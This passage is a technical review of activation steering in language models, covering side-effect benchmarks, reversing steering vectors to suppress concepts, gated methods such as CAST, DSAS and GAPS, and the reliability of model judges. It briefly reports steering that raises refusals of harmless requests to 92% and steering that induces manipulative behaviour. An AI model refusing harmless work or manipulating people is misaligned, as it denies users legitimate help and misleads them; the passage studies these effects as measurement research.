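Perplexity doesn't reliably detect either kind of collapse. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), increasing the strength tenfold lowered the perplexity of text from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B from 60.5 to 19.6, because the text became repetitive and easy to predict, as in "contentment contentment". At the higher strength, perplexity reached 1,870 for Llama 3.2 and exceeded 2,400 for Qwen 2.5, which began to produce Chinese tokens.

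### Side effects across 23 methods

Cross-entropy also can't show which abilities suffer. For that, Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, the suite behind their October 2026 comparison of 23 methods. It has 15 measures. One is concept expression, and eleven are side effects:

- fluency, and relevance to the instruction
- strict instruction following (IFEval)
- language understanding (SuperGLUE), knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (MATH)
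- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones
- two measures of social bias, and one of truthfulness

The other three cover performance in other languages and dependence on the training data. Yang and colleagues tested most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths, using all 500 concepts for the measures that needed less compute and 50 for the rest. They also removed a flaw in AxBench's training data by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both answers in each pair.

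The overall side-effect score is the average of eleven losses, each expressed as a share of its measure's range. Side effects generally grew along with concept expression as strength increased. On Gemma 2 2B, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points with an average loss of 0.11, close to its result on the 9B model. This average can hide a serious failure, because losing the full range of one measure would add only 0.09.

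The table shows results for the 9B model on English instructions, with each adjustable method at the strength that gave its best overall score. Each value is the change in a 0-to-2 rating relative to the unsteered model.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
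| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

This trade-off also occurs with prompting, where more forceful wording in effect works like a higher strength. The fixed prompt is an instruction to include the concept even if the answer then makes no sense. It produces more of the concept than the prompts written for each concept, but the answers are much less relevant.

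Prompting balances concept expression and side effects well even when the eleven measures aren't weighted equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of draws on each model, no method beat the prompts written for each concept on both counts. That share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model when a few measures had most of the weight.

Some weak interventions improved scores on the side-effect measures. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors on the 2B model, the gains in MMLU accuracy disappeared or became losses, so the gains depended on the vectors' direction and didn't come from small disturbances in general. They are compatible with the cross-entropy result because that result is about average loss on the training data, and a particular benchmark can improve even when average loss doesn't.

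A strength that suits one set of prompts may be too high for another. Yang and colleagues chose strengths using English instructions, then applied them to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. On the 2B model, relevance fell more in these languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods that had a clear effect in English. For RePS vectors, the loss of relevance rose from 0.48 to 0.82, although the concept gain barely changed. The theory also implies that the best strength varies with the prompt, because each token's peak depends on the context.

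### Choosing strengths for a fair comparison

The simplest comparison uses one fixed strength for every concept. It favours methods with a well-calibrated scale, such as AcT at λ = 1, and shows what a user would get without any tuning. But the same α is not very comparable across methods or models. For vectors at the same layer number, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried strengths of up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only 500 in a Qwen model, whose hidden states are smaller at that layer. Researchers can instead match how far each method moves the hidden state. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses a common range of angles, from 0° to 180°, for methods that rotate the hidden state, but leaves vector addition on its own scale from −10 to 10. Two methods that move the hidden state equally far can still do different amounts of damage, because later layers are more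 sensitive to some directions than to others.

Tuning the strength for each concept keeps a vector from scoring poorly only because its setting was badly chosen. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models. Some concepts scored well over a wide range of settings, others only in a narrow range. Reaching 95% of the best score found took 13.7 trials on average, or 8.2 when they limited the search to 15 promising layers. Tuning therefore favours methods with more settings to adjust and researchers who can run more trials.

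The score that tuning maximises also matters. In Yang and colleagues' table, ReFT-r1 beats FLAS on concept gain but has a clearly worse overall score, so tuning for concept presence alone would favour strengths that ruin the answers. Like AxBench, *Playing Devil's Advocate* sets aside half of its questions for tuning, but it picks the strength whose effect differs most from that of random vectors, without considering damage to the model.

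The third option is to compare methods at an equal loss of capability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the most concept presence within a set limit on lost quality. This favours methods that cause damage not measured by the tests used to set the limit. The chosen interventions may also exceed the limit on new questions. When Raj allowed a loss of one percentage point, only 37.5% of them passed a check on new data, compared with 72.7% at three points.

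Comparing methods at equal capability loss is still the fairest way to decide which controls a concept better, because it prevents a method from scoring higher just by intervening more strongly. The comparison should cover a wide range of abilities and use several limits on capability loss, since the best method at a small loss may not be the best at a larger one. If each method is tested at only one strength, a higher concept score is good evidence for a method only if its side effects are no worse.

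## Suppressing a concept by reversing the intervention

The term "concept negation" comes from work on prompting image generators. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (Hwang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 tend to draw a pink elephant even when told not to in the prompt. Subtracting a concept's vector from a language model's activations avoids this problem. But reversing an intervention that induces a concept doesn't necessarily remove the concept. A low concept score is also easier to get by accident than a high one.

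### Pink elephants

Newer image generators still often draw objects they are told to leave out. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) had six generators draw pairs of pictures, such as a desk with a lamp and "a desk without a lamp", and measured how much less strongly three recognition models detected the object in the second picture. A score near 1 would mean that the object appeared when requested and disappeared when ruled out. Three open-weight generators scored below 0.04, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09. The object almost never appeared only in the "without" picture, so the generators mostly ignore the negation rather than reverse it.

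Rodríguez and colleagues used Activation Transport to remove three concepts (pink elephant, white bear and gorilla) from pictures by SDXL and FLUX, two open-weight image generators. They fitted the maps on 2,048 photo captions, using the captions with an added phrase such as "with a pink elephant in plain view" as the source and the plain captions as the target. They tested the maps on 512 new captions with phrases such as "a gorilla cannot be seen anywhere". The maps often removed the concept, even though the source captions had all asked for it. This suggests that the two kinds of phrase affect the activations in similar ways.

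Rodríguez and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, to classify each picture as, for example, "a picture of a pink elephant" or "a picture of something". They found that Activation Transport removed the concepts more effectively than ITI-C and kept the pictures closer to the original captions. In some SDXL examples, ITI-C left the gorilla in place and blurred the picture from which it should have removed the elephant. Some FLUX pictures still contained a white bear or a gorilla with Activation Transport at full strength, and others changed in ways unrelated to the concept.

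Using CLIP to check whether the concept is present, rather than whether it is absent, was sensible. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model judges on 600 pictures, and all eight agreed less with people when questions about forbidden features contained a negation.

These results are evidence only about image models. Language models follow instructions to leave something out fairly well, so prompting is a stronger alternative to intervention for them than for image models.

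### Vectors trained for induction, with a minus sign

In May 2025, Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether the vectors they had trained to induce AxBench concepts could also suppress those concepts. They used vectors trained with RePS, their preference method, and vectors trained only to make the example answers likely. They reversed the sign of the strength α for both, without further training.

AxBench concepts rarely appear in ordinary answers, so there would be little to suppress. Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each test instruction so that it called for the concept. In the example they gave that model, the concept is "emoji", and "what is the capital of the moon?" becomes a request to answer with emojis. They compared the vectors with a system prompt that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept. It came before the request and instructed the model being tested to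 avoid the concept, even if that meant not answering directly.

The judge rated concept presence s from 0 to 2 as before, and the suppression test replaced s with 2 − s. The overall score was again the harmonic mean of 2 − s and the ratings for instruction following and fluency.

| Model and layer | Forbidding prompt | Vector trained on example answers | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
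| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

The prompt scored highest in every case, and the RePS vectors reached 58% to 86% of its score. On both Gemma 2 models, the earlier layer worked better, as it had for induction.

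RePS training includes a suppression term, but its vectors were slightly worse than the others at all four Gemma 2 sites and better on Gemma 3, by 0.12 and 0.09. The suppression term may have helped so little because training and testing used different operations. In training, it removed the part of the hidden state that pointed along the vector, while in the test, Wu, Yu and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the vector from the hidden state at every token, whether or not it pointed that way. They also found that the two training methods produce vectors with similar directions.

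Prompting induces concepts better in larger models, but it suppressed them less well in the Gemma 3 models than in the smaller Gemma 2 models. One reason may be that Gemma 3 could write up to 768 tokens and Gemma 2 only 128, since a single mention of the concept can make suppression fail. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of introducing the concept, about 12% of 128-token answers would contain it, compared with 54% of 768-token answers. Larger models may also comply more readily with the user's request for the concept.

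The vectors did better on a separate set of 20 rules about form, such as answering only in Spanish or using emojis. Short programs, rather than a model judge, checked for the concept. RePS vectors beat the prompt forbidding the concept on all four models, for example by 1.104 to 0.769 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving the prompt to the end of the request raised its score enough to beat the vectors on Gemma 2 9B, but not on the Gemma 3 models.

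On Gemma 3 12B, the vectors suppressed emojis, exclamation marks and particular languages well, but the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks poorly. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the model learns more from examples that differ strongly from its usual output. A simpler explanation is that the checking programs count a single passive verb, past-tense verb or double line break anywhere in an answer as full presence of the concept, so most ordinary answers of any real length would fail.

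In one published example, the model was given a prompt, written in capitals, for gift-wrapping instructions in capital letters only. The steering vector made the model answer in normal case, but the model still introduced its answer as a guide "using all capital letters".

A prompt that forbids a concept has a different weakness, because it has to mention the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained classifiers to detect concepts in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only answers that avoided the forbidden concept, but the classifiers still detected it more strongly at the last token than when the prompt didn't mention it, by up to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference peaked at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers, as one would expect if the model reads the instruction and then obeys it. Ramnauth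 and Scassellati also report that the answers stayed closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. For example, a description of a kitchen might avoid knives but still mention chopping boards.

### Testing the 2 − s score

If garbled text doesn't contain the concept, the formula gives it a 2, the best possible rating, so only the ratings for fluency and instruction following can lower its score.

A 0 for fluency or for addressing the request makes the overall score 0, but moderate damage lowers it much less. A clumsy answer that avoids the concept and only partly addresses the request gets a 2 for avoiding the concept and a 1 on each of the other two ratings, for an overall score of 1.2. That is about as high as the best average for RePS vectors.

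*Prototype Language Models* (2026) suppressed sexual and other "not safe for work" content without such a correction, at strengths from 0 to −20. The content score fell at every step and was close to zero at −20, so someone who looked only at that score would have chosen −20. Text quality held steady up to −5 but had dropped sharply by −20.

The results at −5 also show why it helps to compare texts one by one. Of the 32,830 cases in which the unsteered model produced such content, the steered model avoided it in 27,229 (83%). But the steered model also produced it in 2,060 (12%) of the 17,170 cases in which the unsteered model had not. Random variation between generations may explain these new cases, and generating the unsteered texts twice would show how many to expect from that variation alone.

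Scores on the RePS test can also depend on whether the judge sees the rewritten request or the original question, which Wu, Yu and colleagues don't specify. If the judge sees a rewritten request for emojis, an answer without them earns credit for leaving out the concept but loses credit for not fully following the request. Its three scores could be at most 2, 1 and 2, or 1.5 overall. If the judge sees the original question, the same answer could get the full 2.

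The comparison also lacks an unsteered model, which could score well. When Heyman and Vandeputte tested induction by prompting, Gemma 2 2B had an average concept rating of only 0.72. As an invented example that fits this average, suppose 38% of answers were rated 0, 52% were rated 1 and 10% were rated 2, and all of them got 2 for instruction following and 1 for fluency. Their suppression scores would be 1.5, 1.2 and 0, with an average of about 1.2. The unsteered 2B model would then match the RePS vector at layer 10 and beat the one at layer 20. The rewritten requests may evoke the concepts more reliably than Heyman and Vandeputte's prompts did, which would lower the unsteered score. But until someone measures that score, we can't tell from the table how much the vectors suppress the concepts.

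### Why a minus sign doesn't undo induction

Suppose again that the average hidden state is (3, 1) for texts with the concept and (1, 1) for texts without it, so that v = (2, 0). Subtracting v moves (3, 1) to (1, 1), as intended, but it also moves (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which is typical of neither set of texts. Since v is subtracted at every token, this overshoot occurs wherever the concept was already absent. The overshoot could be large in the RePS test, where Wu, Yu and colleagues chose strengths that made the added vector roughly as long as a typical hidden state.

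In the simplified language model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, strong steering away from a concept eventually gives all the probability to the tokens that adding the vector would lower most. These are the tokens most typical of the texts without the concept. If those texts are an arbitrary collection, subtracting the vector promotes whatever is most over-represented in them.

Subtracting some vectors even strengthens the concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) computed differences of means for individual attention heads in three models and for five concepts. Some of these vectors distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it very well, but adding them weakened the concept and subtracting them strengthened it. The effect was consistent across inputs. One possible cause is a head that detects when a topic has already come up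 and makes the model less likely to repeat it, though nobody has tested this.

Torop and colleagues can identify most of these cases without generating any text. They steer one head and look at later heads that also detect the concept. If those heads respond as though the concept had become weaker, the vector's sign needs flipping. This correction improved Inference-Time Intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

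Even with the correct sign, steering can be harder in one direction than the other. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used a single vector to steer sea stories between calm and storm. Making a calm passage stormy was easy, but calming a stormy one was harder. A calm continuation has to avoid every reference to the storm described in the preceding text, whereas a few words are enough to start a storm in a calm passage.

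### Suppressing without promoting

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a partial remedy. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns a direction for each of more than 33,000 labelled concepts during training. Its final hidden state is a sum of these directions, others that the model learns without labels, and a remainder. A linear output layer W then converts the sum into one logit per token. For a concept with direction e, scaled to length 1, the effect on the logit of token v is therefore easy to compute:

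a[v] = W_v · e

Plain subtraction with strength s changes each logit ℓ to

ℓ_v ← ℓ_v − s·a[v]

This lowers the logit of every token with a positive a[v], but raises the logit of every token with a negative one. For the concept "academic and commercial publishing", it suppressed publishing terms but promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The gated version sets negative values of a[v] to zero before subtracting:

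ℓ_v ← ℓ_v − s·ReLU(a[v])

An invented example with three tokens and s = 2 shows the difference:

| Token | Logit | a[v] | Unsteered probability | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "journal" | 3 | 2 | 71% | 2% | 4% |
| "forest" | 2 | 0 | 26% | 49% | 84% |
| "breakpoints" | 0 | −1 | 4% | 49% | 11% |

"Breakpoints" becomes more likely even with the gate, because the probability taken from "journal" is redistributed to other words. But "forest" remains about seven times as likely as "breakpoints", just as it was in the unsteered model, whereas plain subtraction makes them equally likely.

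Even with the gate, the intervention lowers the logit of "journal" where the word means a diary. Madsen and colleagues also combine it with ordinary subtraction of the concept's direction from the hidden states at earlier layers, which has no gate and could still promote opposite content. They set the strength of that subtraction by the most that adding the direction would raise any logit. When the direction is subtracted, the largest rise depends instead on the most negative a[v], which this calibration ignores.

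A gate can also act on the hidden state, as in the suppression term of RePS training. In the two-number example, this gate changes (3, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves (−1, 1) where it is, so it can't overshoot zero. *SHIFT* (2026) uses a similar gate in image generators, scaling the intervention by how closely the prompt's activations align with the concept's direction and switching it off when they point the other way. Fereidouni and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, steering away from a concept only when the preceding text evokes it.

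## Removing a concept only when it is present

Conditional steering methods check for a concept before steering away from it, so that unrelated text stays unchanged. In September 2026, Fereidouni and colleagues added a check on each individual activation, called GAPS, to two such methods, CAST and DSAS. With a fixed limit on damage to the model, adding GAPS suppressed the seven everyday concepts better than CAST or DSAS alone, but at least about half of the concept score remained.

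### CAST: a yes/no gate

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. It uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v makes the model refuse, and the condition vector c detects harmful requests:

h ← h + f(s) · αv

s = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

Here s measures how closely the hidden state lines up with c. Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function, which is omitted here. The gate f is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. A search over training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the side. For Hermes 2 Pro, which has 8 billion parameters, steering switched on when s fell below 0.048 at layer 7.

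Without the gate, the refusal vector raised that model's refusals of harmful requests from 19% to 98%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 92%. With the gate, the model refused only 2% of harmless requests, but its refusals of harmful ones fell to 83% because the gate missed some of them.

The original CAST checks its condition only on the prompt and, if the condition holds, steers every token of the answer. This suits refusal, but a concept such as a balloon may first appear halfway through a story. Fereidouni and colleagues instead check the current hidden state at each token, so steering can turn on or off during the answer.

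### DSAS: a gate that scales the intervention

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the yes/no decision with a number g between 0 and 1:

h ← (1 − g)h + g · T(h)

g = sigmoid(θ·h + b)

T can be any intervention. If T adds αv, the update becomes h + gαv, so g scales the strength. θ and b are the parameters of a linear probe trained to tell unwanted text from neutral text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 32 sentences of each kind. They first projected each hidden state onto five main directions, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can separate 64 sentences by chance.

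An uninformative probe outputs about 0.5 for every token, so DSAS becomes ordinary steering at half strength. An unreliable CAST gate can do more harm, because it may stay closed when steering is needed. In a toxicity test on Gemma 2 2B, the toxicity rate without steering was 18.5%. At the best strength within a limit on damage, a plain difference of means lowered it to 4.5%, and adding DSAS lowered it to 3.5%. CAST lowered it only to 14.1%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues explain that a strict gate leaves most texts unsteered, so increasing the strength hardly helps. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate was 14.2% with the plain difference of means, 11.1% with CAST and 9.8% with DSAS.

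The probe is trained on sentence averages but applied to single tokens. Within toxic comments, it picked out the words that people had marked as toxic moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76. The tokens it classes as toxic and non-toxic are also farther apart than the sentence averages, 2.84 times as far in Gemma 2 2B, so DSAS works best at strengths above 1.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tried to remove "banana", and published continuations of two prompts. On an unrelated prompt about an old man in a forest, the difference of means without DSAS made the model write about creating "an instance of the 'User' class". With DSAS, the model continued the story and wrote that the old man had many children. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, Inference-Time Intervention with DSAS replaced the bananas with cheese, but the difference of means with DSAS made the text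 unreadable, producing "He lives in the file" followed by what looks like a file name.

### GAPS: choosing which activations to change

CAST and DSAS decide when to steer, and then add the whole vector. GAPS also decides which activations to change:

h ← h + α · g(h) · (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

In this formula, v is the mean activation on texts without the concept minus the mean activation on texts with it, so adding v suppresses the concept. The token gate g comes from CAST or DSAS. Each m is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per activation, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An activation therefore changes only when the token gate is open and its entry in each m is 1.

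The *separability gate*, m_sep, drops activations that carry little information about the concept. For each activation, Fereidouni and colleagues compute the AUROC, with values above 0.5 meaning that the activation tends to be higher on texts with the concept. An uninformative activation has an AUROC of 0.5, give or take sampling error. With n₁ and n₂ examples, the standard deviation of that error is

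σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

The gate keeps an activation if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than 7σ₀. With 700 examples on each side, σ₀ = √(1401 / 5,880,000) = 0.0154, so the gate drops activations with an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61. It keeps those far below 0.5 because a concept can lower an activation as well as raise it. The gate is fixed before generation starts.

The *posterior gate*, m_post, depends on the current value x of the activation. Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve (a normal distribution) to the activation's values on texts with the concept and another to its values on texts without it. If both kinds of text are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

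p(concept | x) = p(x | concept) / (p(x | concept) + p(x | no concept))

The gate is 1 when this exceeds one half, which means x fits the unwanted concept better. Suppose the means are 2 with the concept and 0 without it, and the spreads are equal. The boundary is then 1, so the intervention applies to a value of 1.4 but not to 0.6.

The gate only partly addresses the overshoot that reversed vectors cause where a concept is already absent, because it controls whether an activation moves but not how far. In the example, v is −2, so with g = 1 a value of 1.4 moves to −0.6 at α = 1 and to −4.6 at α = 3.

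When the spreads are unequal, the gate can also leave extreme values unchanged. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 with the concept and 2 without it, the gate acts only on values between about 0.76 and 4.57. It doesn't change a value of 5, because the wider curve is higher at extreme values. Texts about one topic may well vary less than texts about many, so the gate could sometimes fail to act on an activation that responds very strongly to the concept.

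The posterior gate can also be a weak detector for a single activation. If the activation's values are equally spread in texts with and without the concept, an AUROC of 0.61 means that the two averages are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The gate would then act on about 58% of values from texts with the concept and 42% from texts without it. Any precision therefore has to come from many activations together and from the token gate.

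### The removal test

Fereidouni and colleagues used the seven OneSeC concepts from the Activation Transport test, with 700 sentences on each side. They intervened on the residual stream at layer 15 of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B and generated 1,000 texts per concept. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each text referred to the concept.

To compare methods at a similar loss of capability, they set two limits. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5%, and the average probability the model gave to the correct answer on MMLU could fall by at most 3%. This probability is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. For Gemma, the limits allowed perplexity to rise from 16.06 to 16.86 and the MMLU probability to fall from 0.586 to 0.568. For each concept, they tried a range of strengths and took the lowest concept score that stayed within both limits.

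The concept columns below show how much of the unsteered score remained, averaged over the seven concepts. The toxicity columns show the share of toxic continuations under the same budget.

| Gates | Concepts, Gemma | Concepts, Qwen | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 100% | 100% | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 64.7% | 66.8% | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST + separability | 69.9% | 62.4% | 2.78% | 3.20% |
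| CAST + posterior | 46.4% | 61.8% | 3.06% | 2.16% |
| CAST + GAPS (both) | 49.5% | 61.4% | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 68.0% | 66.4% | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS + separability | 71.3% | 63.9% | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| DSAS + posterior | 56.2% | 60.4% | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS + GAPS (both) | 53.1% | 59.2% | 0.48% | 2.32% |

GAPS removed more of the concept score than its token gate in every column, by about 15 percentage points on Gemma and 5 to 7 on Qwen, but about half or more of the score remained. Someone who needed a model to stop mentioning churches could not rely on any of these interventions at this limit on side effects. A looser limit would allow stronger steering, which would probably remove more of the concept.

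The budget can also miss damage done by conditional methods. A gate that works well stays mostly closed on Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions, because few of them involve balloons. The intervention acts mostly on texts about the concept, which neither measure covers. A method could therefore stay within the budget and still turn every balloon story into nonsense, as happened with one of the banana continuations. Fereidouni and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the generated texts, so some of the removal they report may be damage. Rating the same texts for fluency would help separate the two.

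### What each gate contributes

Most of the benefit comes from the posterior gate. Used alone, it outperformed the separability gate alone in seven of the eight combinations of model, token gate and task, all except toxicity on Gemma with CAST.

The separability gate is less dependable. On Gemma, adding it to CAST or DSAS made concept removal slightly worse, and the lowest concept score in the table, 46.4%, comes from CAST with the posterior gate alone. A likely reason is the threshold of seven standard deviations, which Fereidouni and colleagues chose by testing values from 5 to 9 on toxicity in Gemma, where they had 5,000 examples on each side. With that many examples, σ₀ is 0.0058 and the gate drops only activations with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54. With 700 examples, the same threshold drops a band more than two and a half times as wide, which may include activations that are weak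 individually but useful together. Tuning the threshold on concept removal would test this.

The ablation also includes a simpler *range gate*, which acts when an activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean on texts with the concept. The posterior gate beat it in all eight combinations. This is unsurprising when the mean activations with and without the concept are close, because the range gate then barely distinguishes the two kinds of text. If the means are 0.4 standard deviations apart and the spreads are equal, it also acts on about 98% of values from texts without the concept.

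It is less clear why the posterior gate works. It may pick out activations that express the concept, as intended. But it also leaves many activations unchanged at each step, which should reduce the side effects of steering and allow a higher strength. Comparing it with a gate that picks the same number of activations at random would help distinguish these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one.

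The separability gate selects activations only for how well they detect the concept, but good detectors can be poor at steering, as the linear probes on AxBench showed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that were present in the hidden state but not aligned with the model's output, and steering had no effect on them. Across 24 families of concepts, a measure of that alignment had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart a behaviour's positive and negative activations were and how well steering induced it.

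Fereidouni and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment at layer 18. GAPS again gave equal or lower perplexity than CAST or DSAS at the same toxicity rate, on both models. They did not repeat the concept removal experiment at that layer, so intervening at another layer might remove more of the seven concepts.

### Why toxicity was easier to remove

With DSAS and GAPS, toxicity in Gemma fell from 6.52% to 0.48% (from 326 toxic continuations to 24 out of 5,000). This left 7% of the unsteered toxicity rate, compared with 53% of the concept score. It was by far the best toxicity result. In the other three combinations, GAPS left 33% to 36% of the unsteered toxicity rate and 49% to 61% of the concept score. Fereidouni and colleagues also tuned the separability threshold on Gemma with DSAS and GAPS, although every threshold they tried gave a toxicity rate of 0.70% or less.

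The amount of data may explain part of the remaining difference. The toxicity vectors and gates came from about seven times as many examples, which gives better estimates of every average, spread and AUROC.

The perplexity budget may also favour toxicity suppression over concept suppression. Wikipedia contains little abuse but plenty of sentences about churches, books and football. An intervention that correctly suppresses "church" will make the model worse at predicting the sentences about churches, which uses up some of the budget. This fits the results for Gemma, where CAST and DSAS, at the chosen strengths, slightly lowered perplexity when they suppressed toxicity (to 15.88 and 15.76) and raised it when they suppressed concepts (to 16.70 and 16.63). On Qwen, perplexity rose in both tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation.

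A third possibility is that toxicity is a way of writing, while a church is part of what the text is about. A model can often continue an offensive prompt politely, but it can't easily continue a story set in a church without referring to the church. Bas and Novak found a related difference when inducing concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored about as well as prompting on misaligned behaviour such as manipulation (71.3 against 69.4 out of 100), but far worse on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires specific knowledge.

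Topics aren't always hard to steer, though. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to induce 150 concepts in three small models. In Gemma 2 2B, difference-of-means vectors induced topics, personas and other broad concepts in 27% of attempts, compared with 12% for surface features such as emojis. If topics are easy to induce but hard to remove, it may be because the preceding text keeps bringing the topic back.

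Models also sometimes correct themselves under steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that drift off topic, stop with a remark such as "wait, that's not right", and return to the question while the steering is still on. A model could return to a suppressed concept in the same way, but this probably explains little of the concept score that survived, because Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself in only 3.8% of cases and smaller models did so less often.

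### What the average over seven concepts can hide

An average of 50% of the unsteered score could mean that every concept's score was halved. It could also mean that the scores for three concepts didn't change and those for the other four fell to 12.5%, in which case the method would work well for some concepts and have no effect on others.

The average also ignores how common each concept was to begin with. In this invented example with two concepts, both outcomes average 50%:

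| | Church | Balloon | Average remaining | Total mentions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40% of texts | 1% of texts | – | – |
| Outcome A | 4% (a tenth remains) | 0.9% (nine tenths remain) | 50% | 12% |
| Outcome B | 36% (nine tenths remain) | 0.1% (a tenth remains) | 50% | 88% |

Outcome A removes most mentions of the two concepts and outcome B removes very few.

Rare concepts also make the average unreliable. Fereidouni and colleagues report concept scores only as a share of the unsteered score, so the unsteered rates are unknown. In the repeat of the Activation Transport test, the seven concepts appeared in about 2% of unsteered Gemma 2 texts. At that rate, 1,000 texts would contain about 20 mentions of a concept, and chance alone would often change that count by four or five. Choosing the lowest score from several steering strengths then makes removal look better than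 it is. This problem would be small if the prompts often evoked the concepts.

Robertson and colleagues warn that a concept with a poor result at a shared setting may need a different setting. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept but used layer 15 for all seven, so a concept that barely changed in the removal test might have a good vector at another layer.

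## How accurately a model judges whether a concept is present

Nearly all the concept scores in these experiments come from a model judge. Comparisons with human readers and other judges suggest that a model judge can rank methods and settings well when the differences are large. It is less reliable for absolute scores and for texts that come close to a concept without containing it.

### Judging designs

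In the simplest design, used in the seven-concept test, the judging model is given a dictionary definition of the concept and answers yes or no to whether the concept is present in a text. The share of texts marked yes is easy to interpret, but a passing mention counts as much as a whole page about the concept.

AxBench's ratings from 0 to 2 separate those two cases. The judge reads a short description of the concept, writes a brief explanation and then gives a number. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reproduces the prompts and uses a separate call for each of the concept, instruction and fluency ratings, so that no rating can influence another. However, a 1 can mean either that the concept is barely present or that it is present but awkwardly worked in.

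Robertson and colleagues described each concept in a few sentences and used a scale from 0 to 100 with labels only at the two ends. For emotions and personality traits, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* labels five points on the same scale, including "faint" at 25 and "clearly present" at 50. It asks for all three ratings in a single reply and relies on an instruction to keep them separate.

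In September 2026, Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, introduced a comparison of three texts. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can find the sparse-autoencoder feature that best represents a concept, and part of the score depends on how well the feature steers Gemma 2 9B. For each of 20 instructions, the model writes an unsteered answer, a steered answer, and an answer steered in a random direction of the same length. GPT-4o sees all three in shuffled order, labelled only A, B and C, and rates each from 0 to 4 for the concept. It does this twice, with a new shuffle the second time. If T is the average rating for each kind of answer, then

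steering score = 100 × max(0, (T_steered − max(T_unsteered, T_random)) / 4)

With averages of 3.0, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 100 × 2.4 / 4 = 60.

In the three-way design, an unusually strict or lenient reply from the judge affects all three answers. Hiding which method produced each answer isn't unique to this design, because a judge can also read unlabelled texts one at a time. Shuffling the answers can't hide which one keeps mentioning cats, and seeing them side by side might lead the judge to exaggerate their differences. Rating the same answers one at a time would show whether this happens and by how much.

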